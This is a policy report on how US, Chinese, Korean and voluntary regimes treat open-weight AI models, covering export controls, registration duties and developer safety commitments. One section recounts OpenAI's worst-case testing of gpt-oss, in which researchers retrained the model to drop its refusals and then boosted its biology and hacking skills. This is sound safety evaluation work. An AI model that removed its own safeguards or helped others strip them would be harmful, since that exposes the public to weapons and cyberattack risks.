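When someone in Toronto sends Fable a question, the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers and only the answer is sent to Canada. The Commerce Department treated this as an export of the model, though many lawyers doubt that it is one.

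Their best evidence is Commerce's past position. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if the provider doesn't transfer the underlying technology or source code. Cloud companies have relied on those opinions since, and they were still on the BIS website when Mayer Brown wrote about the letter. Mayer Brown also thinks a pending bill to give BIS power over remote access, the Remote Access Security Act, suggests that BIS doesn't have that power yet. This is weaker evidence, because Congress sometimes passes a law just to settle a doubt.

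The wording of the regulations supports the same conclusion. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. As the Harvard Law Review essay explains, BIS decided in 2016 that potential access to technology isn't enough, because the person must learn something about the technology itself. A Fable user sees answers but not the weights, architecture or source code.

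Commerce could respond that a model's answers reveal more than they seem to, because a company can distill the model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the replies. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of copying its models' abilities this way, so it would be awkward for the company to dismiss the risk. But the regulations already accept a similar risk with ordinary software. Giving a foreign national in the US a compiled program isn't a deemed export, although a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Distillation is also laborious, and it copies some of what a model can do without recovering its weights.

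Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested another theory, that an individual answer might be controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. This would avoid the argument about release, since the user plainly receives the answer. The theory might apply to a model that explained how to build a particular weapon, but it doesn't fit the June letter, in which Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and named no controlled items that their answers would help someone make.

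Lutnick's two legal grounds also raise problems. One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security, and the other concerns military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking capabilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign spies. But the second ground is a strange basis for denying access to a law firm in Canada.

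Under the existing rules, the case against Commerce looks stronger. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the letter, arguing partly that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Since Commerce has withdrawn the requirement, a court could decide that there is nothing left to rule on, and it would remain unsettled whether Commerce could impose such a requirement if it sent another letter.

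### Why published weights escape

Publishing weights gives foreigners the model itself, which is far more than they get from hosted access. Yet under section 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations, software and technology generally fall outside export control once they are available to the public without restrictions on further distribution, which can be done simply by posting a file on a public website.

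The Harvard Law Review essay connects this exception to the First Amendment's protection of free access to information. The exception also has a practical basis because, as Reddie notes, nobody can stop published weights from spreading worldwide, so a licence requirement would bind only people who chose to respect it.

The essay suggests that Anthropic might have relied on the same exception, since so many people used its models. That seems doubtful, because Anthropic had made the service widely available without ever distributing the software.

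An open-weight developer still has reason to check its licence, because if users may not redistribute the weights, Commerce could argue that they aren't "published" under the regulations. Ergo's requirement that larger companies get a separate agreement before selling API access probably doesn't create this problem, because it restricts a service rather than redistribution of the weights.

The exception does not cover weights until they are published. Export law fits the transfer of unpublished weights more easily than it fits hosted access, because handing over weights transfers the technology itself. Commerce could therefore send an is-informed letter to a developer about to publish a dangerous model, and would have a better legal argument than it had against Anthropic. The developer might respond that the government was censoring a publication. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that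 source code can be protected speech, but courts have not settled whether weights, which humans cannot read, can be too.

Commerce would need to know about the model in time to use this power. The European Commission's notification rule means it should hear about such a model months ahead. The US has no equivalent federal rule, and the August framework exempts the developer from the review that might have alerted officials. Unless the developer volunteers the information, Commerce could learn about the weights only once they are public.

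Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risk after an open model is published, but only at the right chokepoints. Controls on chips, an obvious candidate, can make the model slower or more expensive to use in some countries, though they affect harmless users as much as dangerous ones.

The government could also narrow the exception for published material, as it has for computer files used to produce guns on 3D printers or similar machines. Under section 734.7, those files can remain subject to export control even after someone posts them online. A similar rule for weights would give Commerce a legal basis for requiring a licence before publication. China has proposed export rules that would apply to published weights but not to hosted access.

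## What must developers register or report in China and South Korea?

China's rules distinguish between hosting a model and publishing its weights. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have needed a security assessment and an official filing. Since October 2026, companies that send certain AI technology abroad have had to register first, and this probably applies to developers that only publish weights. South Korea's law is closer to California's, with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and no exemption for open models, but few if any open-weight models are large enough to trigger its safety duties.

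### China's filing for public services

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023. The measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm, according to *監管概覽*, the regulatory chapter of a draft Hong Kong listing document. In practice, general chatbots fall under this requirement.

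Providers must submit the algorithm filing within ten working days of launch, with their name, a description of the service and the type of algorithm, and a self-assessment. Developers of large models also go through a fuller review before opening a service to the public.

The assessment mostly covers what the model writes. Under TC260-003, a 2024 technical document that set out the method, the provider tests the model on at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse. The listed risks range from subversion to discrimination and infringement of other people's rights.

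A developer that only publishes weights doesn't appear to need a filing, because it doesn't generate content for anyone. The Interim Measures expressly exclude organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A company that downloads the weights and opens a public chatbot in China must file, even though it didn't train the model. Offering the model through an API also counts as a service. A bank that runs a copy only for its own staff doesn't need to file.

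The host may find the assessment difficult because it knows little about how the developer trained the model. Under TC260-003, companies building on someone else's foundation model were supposed to choose one that already had a filing. A developer that wants Chinese companies to host its weights therefore has a commercial reason to file, whether or not it must.

Moonshot and DeepSeek publish weights, but they also run public chatbots in China, so they have to file anyway. A hosted service can pass the assessment partly because of filters on its servers, which aren't included with the downloaded weights. However, Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Chinese models have a degree of political discipline in the weights themselves, so some political control remains after download.

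Reporting duties also fall on the host. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. Since November 2025, separate rules have required network operators in China to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure. If an attacker used a downloaded model to break into a power company, the power company, rather than the model's developer, would have to report the incident.

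### What Announcement No. 48 covers

A temporary registration duty took effect in China on 16 October 2026, the day the commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry issued Announcement No. 48. The duty lasts until a revised catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence, comes into force. The ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of which concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. Comments closed on 15 November, and the new export controls are still a proposal.

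A company must register through the commerce ministry's online system before exporting any technology on the draft list. The duty extends to exports that had started but weren't complete by 16 October. It applies when:

- a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling intellectual property
- it licenses technology from China for use abroad
- the technology's owner or actual controller in China changes to a foreign entity
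- the ministry tells companies to register in some other case

A licence that lets anyone in the world use a model fits the second case fairly well, although the announcement doesn't mention weights. The ministry's spokesperson also treated open-sourcing as a form of technology export.

The registration form suits a sale to a known customer. It has fields for the recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected value of the export. An open-weight release has no single recipient or destination, and its price is usually zero. The announcement gives no guidance on what the developer should enter in these fields for such a release. It also doesn't set a waiting period or give the ministry an express power to refuse a registration.

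In an interview reported by the state news agency Xinhua, the spokesperson explained how the permanent controls would work (谢 and 黄, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). The main question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country.

| What a Chinese developer does with a restricted model | Treatment under the proposed controls |
|---|---|
| Offers it abroad through an API, website or app | Outside the controls |
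| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | Outside the controls |
| Runs it on the developer's own cloud abroad | Needs a licence, which can be automatic |
| Installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Needs a licence |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Needs a licence, which is automatic |
| Passes on weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

The location of the servers therefore matters even when the customer sees no difference. A developer can serve German customers from Beijing without exporting the model, but it needs a licence to move the weights to its own data centre in Frankfurt. This is almost the reverse of the US position in June, when the Commerce Department restricted hosted access to two models while published weights stayed outside export law.

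Open-source releases have an easier path in two ways. The main text of the announcement excludes technology already in the public domain. It doesn't include the automatic licences for new open-source releases, which come from the spokesperson's answers, reproduced in 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The ministry expects companies with an automatic licence to be able to export almost as soon as they file. For an ordinary licence, the authorities have up to 30 working days to decide on the application, and up to 15 more to check the signed contract.

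The spokesperson did not define "open source". If the ministry adopted a strict definition, a developer that charges large hosting companies to use its model might have to apply for an ordinary licence. That seems unlikely, because the ministry is keen to be seen supporting open models, but companies will need a definition before the rules become final.

### Models that nobody may export

The draft also lists prohibited technologies, which companies can't get a licence to export. According to 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), the list includes models trained on China's "core data" and high-performance agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. Core data is a legal category for information closely tied to national security, the economy or people's livelihoods. The open-source path presumably doesn't cover prohibited technologies, because it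 still requires a licence, though an automatic one. It is also unclear whether companies could offer hosted access to prohibited models, since the spokesperson mentioned only restricted models when excluding APIs.

Two entries on hacking could matter more for general models. The draft would prohibit exports of AI technology that generates and mutates malware, and restrict exports of AI technology that helps find software vulnerabilities. A capable coding model can do some of both. Most open-weight models would be unaffected if officials applied these entries only to specialised tools. But if officials applied them to any model with these capabilities, the best open-weight models could need a licence whatever their size, and developers might be unable to publish some of them.

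A model outside the catalogue may still be subject to export controls. *AI 企业出海（三）*, a guide from the law firm Han Kun (刘, 蒋 and colleagues, 2026), explains that China has a separate system for goods, services and technologies with both civilian and military uses. Announcement No. 48 does not change that system.

### The numbers in circulation

Three thresholds for large models have circulated online: more than 2 trillion parameters, more than 10^26 FLOP of training compute, and capability in the global top ten. None of them is in the main text of the announcement, which leaves technical details to an annex. The parameter figure has good support, since the business news outlet Caixin (财新网) reported it in *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) on the day the draft came out. All three appear in *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state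 broadcaster CCTV.

Yuyuan Tantian gave the thresholds as examples and did not explain whether a model must pass one or all of them. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (Stan, 2026) presents them as alternatives.

The difference is large for open-weight models, because parameters and compute can diverge widely. Suppose a developer trains a model on 40 trillion tokens, as Meta did with Llama 4 Scout. To reach 10^26 FLOP in the main run, the model would need

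10^26 ÷ (6 × 40 × 10^12) ≈ 4 × 10^11 active parameters

or about 400 billion. A model with 2 trillion parameters would have to use a fifth of them for every token. Mistral Large 4 and Amazon's Ergo each use about a twentieth. A Chinese model built like them, with 2 trillion parameters and the same amount of training text, would pass the parameter threshold with only about a quarter of the compute.

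If meeting one threshold is enough, the parameter threshold will probably cover open-weight models well before the compute threshold does. The top-ten test is harder to apply because rankings differ and a model can drop out when competitors release better ones, but unlike a fixed number, it moves with the frontier. The ministry has promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced.

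According to Yuyuan Tantian, the draft restricts any model trained on "important data", regardless of size. This legal category covers data that could endanger national security or public safety if leaked or misused. Outsiders usually can't tell from published weights whether a developer used such data, so officials would have to rely on what the company tells them or inspect its records.

### DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot

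DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered by 22 October, according to a post by Yuyuan Tantian that doesn't identify the models. Stan notes that neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions about the registrations.

English accounts made the registration sound like permission. In the translation Stan quotes, the companies obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". The Chinese wording is closer to "completed" open-source release and licensing abroad, which describes something the companies did after registering. This fits the announcement better, since the announcement sets up a registration rather than an approval.

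Moonshot is a better test of the rules because more is known about its model. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro in the 3-trillion-parameter class, well above the reported threshold. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, almost three weeks after the registration duty took effect. It put them on Hugging Face, an American company's site, so the weights left China.

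The exclusion covers technology already in the public domain. The weights of K3.1 Pro were new, though Moonshot could argue that much of the technology was already public because people could download the earlier Kimi K3. If exceeding the parameter threshold is enough, Moonshot probably had to register before publishing.

There is no public confirmation that Moonshot registered K3.1 Pro. The Yuyuan Tantian post doesn't show whether it did, because the post appeared shortly before Moonshot introduced the model. TechNode reported the release as an ordinary product launch. Moonshot may have registered without announcing it, as a company would with most government forms, or the ministry may have told Moonshot that it didn't need to register.

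### A curb or a supervised channel

Many observers outside China saw the proposal as a threat to open models. On the day of the announcement, Saillofest (2026) asked in *Pékin prépare un contrôle inédit sur l'exportation de ses modèles d'IA* whether it was the end of large Chinese open-source models. The worry had some basis, because Chinese authorities had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai before July about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report.

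Chinese officials present the proposal as routine. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* describes it as part of the ministry's ordinary management of technology trade. Yuyuan Tantian argues that the rules set boundaries for companies and leave most AI technology free to export. Lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that companies now mainly wanted clearer operating instructions.

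The evidence so far favours the second reading. Officials gave open-source releases the quickest route instead of leaving them under ordinary licensing. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model, came out during the comment period. China also gains a good deal from open weights. Webster, writing two months before the proposal, notes that they bring Chinese developers users, investors and goodwill abroad. He adds that these developers would struggle to serve everyone themselves because advanced chips are scarce.

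Once the catalogue is final, Chinese officials could restrict model releases more easily than before. They could replace automatic licences with ordinary ones for a particular kind of model, and they would already know which companies were about to publish. Catherine Thorbecke makes roughly this point in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026). Webster thinks that even without the new rules, the government could stop a Chinese company from releasing weights, by legal means or otherwise, and that a serious cyber threat to China's own interests might persuade it to.

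These controls don't test whether a model is safe to publish. The ministry gave safety as a reason for them, citing attacks on critical infrastructure, but the registration details in the announcement don't include test results, safeguards or a risk estimate. Officials have no time to run their own tests, because the automatic licence is issued almost as soon as an application is filed. As Yuyuan Tantian argues, testing a model is far cheaper than training one, so research institutes and governments can do it once the weights are open, but tests at that stage can't stop the release.

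Moonshot removed hacking data from K3.1 Pro's training, saying it did not want to release open weights that extended "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The filing for public services and the export registration left that decision to the company, because neither required it to measure that frontier or stay behind it. Chinese developers have also made voluntary safety commitments, which are separate from the filing and the registration.

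### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 imposes safety duties on AI businesses whose systems exceed a training compute threshold, set by decree at 10^26 FLOP, the same as California's. Under the decree, the system must also be among the most advanced and carry a risk of broad, serious effects on people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights. When the Act took effect, Korean officials said they knew of no model, Korean or foreign, that met all these criteria.

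A business that does meet them must:

- identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life cycle
- set up a risk-management system to monitor and respond to safety incidents
- submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT

The Act's requirement combines assessment and reporting. The Act requires a company to be able to respond to incidents and to show the ministry its arrangements. Unlike the incident-reporting rules in the EU and California, it does not set a deadline for notifying the ministry of a particular death or cyberattack.

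The Act has no open-source exemption. It defines an AI developer as a business that develops and provides AI, and it applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. It could therefore cover a foreign company that publishes weights for Koreans to download. The company could carry out the risk assessment before release, but would have difficulty monitoring incidents on other people's computers. The Act doesn't specify how far its monitoring duty extends to downloaded copies.

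For now the question is mostly theoretical. SK Telecom's A.X K1, one of the largest Korean open-weight models, has 519 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active, and would need to be trained on about 500 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. By the earlier estimates, Ergo and Mistral Large 4 are probably well below it too, although both seem to be above the EU threshold.

A foreign company with no address or office in Korea must appoint a representative there if its total annual revenue exceeds 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million), its revenue from AI services exceeds 10 billion won, or its AI services average at least a million daily users in Korea. The representative's duties include submitting the safety results to the ministry. An open-weight developer could have many users in Korea and still fall below the user threshold, because its user figures don't include people running downloaded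 copies.

The maximum fine under the Act is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines, which runs until 22 January 2027 at the earliest. Even after that, the ministry can fine a developer for neglecting the safety duties only if the developer disobeys an order to correct the problem.

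## How do voluntary commitments treat open weights, and how do they differ from law?

Moonshot voluntarily cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, and many other developers have promised to do more than the law required at the time. Companies made the main promises to the White House in 2023, at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and through a Chinese industry alliance in December 2024. None of these commitments forbids a company from publishing its weights, and they give fairly little guidance on when it shouldn't.

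### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first set of promises in July 2023. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, joined two months later, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They agreed to test models, partly through outside experts, for dangers such as helping users build weapons or hack systems, and to publish a report with each significant new model.

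The companies also agreed to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights". The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which contains the full text, says a company should limit access to staff who need it, watch for insider threats and store the weights securely. According to the fact sheet in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies agree that weights should be released "only when intended and when security risks are considered". A company that intentionally publishes its weights therefore keeps this promise if it has considered the security risks, whatever it concludes.

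The companies also agreed to develop watermarks or similar marks for AI-generated audio and images, a promise that works best when the developer keeps the weights private. A developer can mark everything its own servers produce, but someone running a downloaded copy can often remove the step that adds the mark.

It is unclear which open-weight models the White House commitments cover. Promises about particular models apply only to those more powerful than "the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. If that means the frontier of July 2023, the promises now cover nearly every serious open-weight model. If the frontier moves, they cover almost none, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. The examples favour the first reading, but no regulator or court is responsible for settling the question. The companies also intended the commitments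 to last only until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force, but did not specify which country's regulations. A company could argue that the EU AI Act or California's SB 53 has already ended some of the commitments.

Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Zhipu, the Chinese developer now called Z.ai. The list grew in February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

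Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable and explain how the company would keep risks below them. If the company couldn't do so, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

This is the closest any of the three texts comes to a rule on publishing weights. The Seoul text doesn't define "deploy", but publishing a model for anyone to use surely counts. A signatory should therefore keep the weights private if the risk would cross its threshold once users removed the safeguards. However, the company sets the threshold and judges whether the risk crosses it. The text mentions weights only in promises to secure "unreleased" ones.

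The Chinese commitments do mention open source. Seventeen companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), available in AGORA. They promised to "adopt appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives" and to test models before each release or update, but didn't define "appropriate".

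Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, finds that the Chinese and Seoul commitments have much in common. The main difference is that the Seoul signatories focused on red lines, while the Chinese signatories promised more on data and infrastructure security. A Chinese signatory has therefore promised to be careful when it publishes weights, but hasn't promised to withhold them if the risk exceeds some level.

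Several of the Chinese promises also suit hosted models better than open-weight ones. Signatories agreed to encrypt the data that passes through a running model, control access to it, and monitor the hardware and software on which they deploy AI. When a hospital runs a downloaded copy, only the hospital can do these things.

Moonshot was not among the original signatories of any of the three texts, although it now publishes the strongest open-weight model.

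### What a company must show before it publishes weights

OpenAI has the clearest test for published weights. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company asked before releasing the models in August 2025. The first was whether an attacker could retrain the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. "High" is a level in OpenAI's safety framework. In biology, it means a model could give novices meaningful help in making known biological threats.

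Meta and Amazon have more general conditions for release, so whether they can release a model depends largely on which safeguards they count. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (April 2026), Meta replaced its original framework with one it called more rigorous. Its first assessment under the new framework, the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, found the risks of the Muse Spark model acceptable for "deployment within Meta AI", the company's assistant.

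The next version was more capable. According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), it reached the framework's "high risk" threshold before Meta added safeguards. Meta released it in July after concluding that several layers of safeguards had reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower".

A month later, Meta returned to open weights. It published Muse Glimmer and promised the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 (Ars Technica, *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot*, 2026). By December, Amazon was comparing Ergo with an open-weight model it listed as "Muse Spark Open". If the safeguards on version 1.1 included filters on Meta's servers, Meta couldn't reuse that assessment for downloadable weights. It would need to show that the risk was moderate without the filters.

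Amazon promises "appropriate safeguards" before it deploys any model that reaches one of its critical capability thresholds, according to its entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Since few safeguards still work once a model's weights are published, Amazon probably needs to show that an open-weight model such as Ergo stays below the thresholds.

| Company | What it has promised to show | What this means for published weights |
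|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | For gpt-oss, no "High" capability after hostile retraining and no significant advance on open models in biology | Designed for them |
| Meta | Risk "moderate or lower" after safeguards | Depends on whether the safeguards survive download |
| Amazon | Appropriate safeguards for models that reach a critical threshold | Probably has to stay below the threshold |
| Google, Microsoft, Mistral | Under the Seoul text, risk below the company's own thresholds | Should assume users remove safeguards |
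| Nvidia | Under the White House text, internal and external testing, with a public report | No stated level of risk at which to hold back |
| Z.ai | Under the Seoul text, risk below its own thresholds; under the Chinese text, testing and appropriate open-source measures | Should assume users remove safeguards |

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025. It had announced the models in March and postponed them indefinitely in July over security concerns, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*.

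Meanwhile, its researchers had tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars to spend on computing, who could retrain a finished model but not build one from scratch. The researchers first rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests, which cut its refusals almost to zero without making it noticeably less capable. They then trained one version further in biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking exercises.

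They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below "High", and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The retrained model scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's four main biology tests and below it on the other three. It was generally slightly stronger than the other open-weight models. Training on hacking exercises barely helped, and the retrained model stayed below o3. No model could break into any of the simulated networks without hints.

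OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach "High" even after retraining, and OpenAI published the weights. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to the retrained version.

Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain the other open models they compared with gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with those models and overestimated what gpt-oss would add. But they may also have underestimated what an attacker could do with gpt-oss, because a determined one could collect more training data, build better tools, or teach the model the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out.

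The study also gives a reason to be cautious about filtering as a safeguard. OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half before training gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that cut. More thorough filtering might still work, since about half the data in those datasets remained.

The law required almost none of this testing. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. Even if every chip had run at about 10^15 operations a second, roughly its peak speed at the usual precision, the total would be

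(2.1 × 10^6 hours) × (3,600 seconds per hour) × (10^15 FLOP per second) ≈ 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP

which is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The EU's rules for general-purpose models had applied for three days when OpenAI published the weights under an Apache 2.0 licence. OpenAI therefore probably needed little more than a copyright policy and a summary of its training data.

OpenAI has since published two more open-weight models, gpt-oss-safeguard, which companies can use to sort content by their own safety rules (heise online's *OpenAI Releases New Open-Weight Reasoning Model*). Its closed models have become much more capable, and in September 2026 it rated one of them, Astra, "Critical" for hacking, a level above "High" and the first time it had given a model that rating (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*). With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and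 work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI couldn't publish Astra's weights under the standard it used for gpt-oss.

OpenAI's second question has the same weakness as Mistral's possible defence of Large 4, because it gets easier to pass each time another developer publishes a stronger open model. Wallace and colleagues recognise this and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk. They also expected even fairly small open models might reach "High" if progress continued at a similar pace.

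### Where promises and laws differ

| | Voluntary commitments | Laws |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Companies that sign | Any developer the law covers, willing or not |
| What triggers the duty | Usually a model near or beyond the frontier, as the company judges it | Usually training compute, together with release or, in some cases, training |
| Who checks | Mostly the company, with outside testers it chooses | A public authority, though often from the company's own documents |
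| What a breach costs | Mainly reputation and goodwill | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover in the EU; up to $1 million per violation in California |
| Whether the developer can change the text | Yes, for its own framework | No, though it can usually revise the framework that the law requires |

Law's clearest advantage over voluntary commitments is that it binds developers that haven't agreed to it. Moonshot can stay out of every voluntary scheme, but the EU AI Act still applies to it if it makes a model available in the EU.

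It is less clear whether voluntary commitments or laws are stricter about which models they cover. A company can apply its framework to any model that worries it, including an efficient one below the legal compute thresholds, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It can also decide that a model isn't at the frontier and skip the test. A legal compute threshold leaves less room for that judgement.

Companies also do most of the checking on their voluntary commitments themselves. Before the Paris summit, for example, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) described how well the company was meeting its Bletchley and Seoul promises. Reports like this are useful, but the company decides what to include. By contrast, an EU regulator can demand documents and test the model.

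None of the three texts includes a penalty, though a company that breaks a promise may lose customers or face a claim that it misled them. Governments can also put pressure on a company that refuses to cooperate. OpenAI widened access to GPT-5.6 only after a nominally voluntary US review. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) describes the review as the first of its kind. Chinese companies have a similar reason to take their commitments seriously. Singer points out that the think tank behind the commitments belongs to the industry ministry, and that earlier pledges from the same alliance laid the foundation for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

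Companies can rewrite their frameworks. Meta replaced its framework four months before it returned to open weights, and Amazon calls its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* a "living document". The Seoul signatories may change their approach if they publicly explain why. This flexibility is useful because a framework from 2024 would by now miss much of what models can do. But it also lets a company relax a threshold just before its next model would cross it.

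California has partly closed that gap, because SB 53 requires large frontier developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Developers can still revise their frameworks, but must publish a justification for any material change. Ergo probably falls below the law's compute threshold, so Amazon's commitments about it remain voluntary in California.

Voluntary commitments can be stricter in substance than the laws. The Seoul signatories agreed not to deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. California and New York both considered banning unreasonably risky releases but dropped the proposals. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to the Seoul commitment among the laws and the codes linked to them, but Meta, which signed at Seoul, refused to sign the Code.

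### The UK and Japan

The UK has no equivalent of the EU's or California's duties for frontier developers and relies mainly on cooperation. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, had no legal power to require this access. By late April 2024, three of the four developers had yet to provide it, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

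Like CAISI in the US, the UK's AI Security Institute can freely test open weights once they are public, but it needs the developer's agreement to see them earlier. The British government said in July 2024 that it would seek to regulate developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill of its own by the end of 2025.

Japan passed an AI law in May 2025 that tells companies to cooperate with government policy but sets no fines for those that don't. Japan also led the G7's Hiroshima Process, which produced a voluntary reporting scheme that the OECD runs. Companies answer questions about how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers.

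The Hiroshima reporting framework gives outsiders comparable information, but companies can limit their answers to their hosted models. In its answers for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI says it detects misuse through classifiers and content reviews and responds by acting within its platform. These measures don't cover people who run gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, on their own computers.

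### Do companies keep their promises for open releases?

Most of the evidence about how companies carry out their voluntary commitments comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI described its gpt-oss tests in enough detail for outsiders to criticise them. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* treats the Chinese commitments as part of a wider adoption of foreign safety practices. According to a reader's comment on AI Frontiers, DeepSeek and other signatories disclosed in July 2025 how they had carried out those commitments. Outsiders have much less evidence about the promise to secure unreleased weights, because most companies disclose little about how they secure them.

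Documentation is easier to check, since anyone can read the model card that accompanies published weights. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. They found that:

- 498 had a model card
- 425 stated a licence
- 376 had fields specifically about safety
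- 106 had an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses

The safety information was often thin. Many developers warned that a model "may generate harmful content" without explaining what they had tested or when the safeguards failed. The researchers also counted safety-related words and found that popular models had no better coverage than others. Coverage varied mainly by developer, with Meta and Google covering more safety topics and Alibaba covering fewer for its Qwen models. Alibaba had promised in the Chinese commitments to disclose its safety measures and inform the public of potential risks, so its lower coverage is some evidence that it has done less than it could.

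Word counts aren't strong evidence of a broken promise, though, because they don't measure how carefully a developer tested a model, and a company may publish its safety results elsewhere. Many of the most-downloaded models are also small or old, and the White House and Seoul commitments cover only models at or beyond the frontier. The counts show how unevenly developers document open models, but they don't measure how often signatories keep their commitments.

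The study's findings on use policies are more worrying for anyone who relies on them as a safeguard. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but the model cards and licences don't mention it, so many users may never see it. Most of the models have permissive licences such as Apache 2.0, which grant broad rights without making users accept extra conditions. Chae and colleagues argue that a separate list of forbidden uses conflicts with such a licence and may have no legal force. OpenAI published gpt-oss under Apache 2.0 with a separate usage policy, which may have the same problem.

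## Where do open-weight releases fall outside existing duties?

A law can bind a developer that has made no voluntary commitments, but only if the law's definitions cover the model, the person responsible and the harm. Open-weight releases often fall outside one of these definitions. Officials openly created some of the gaps, such as the EU's open-source exemption and the exemption of American open models from federal review. Others result from general rules on compute, modification or revenue, which also apply to closed models but exclude fewer of the leading closed models than of the leading open ones.

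### Models below the compute thresholds

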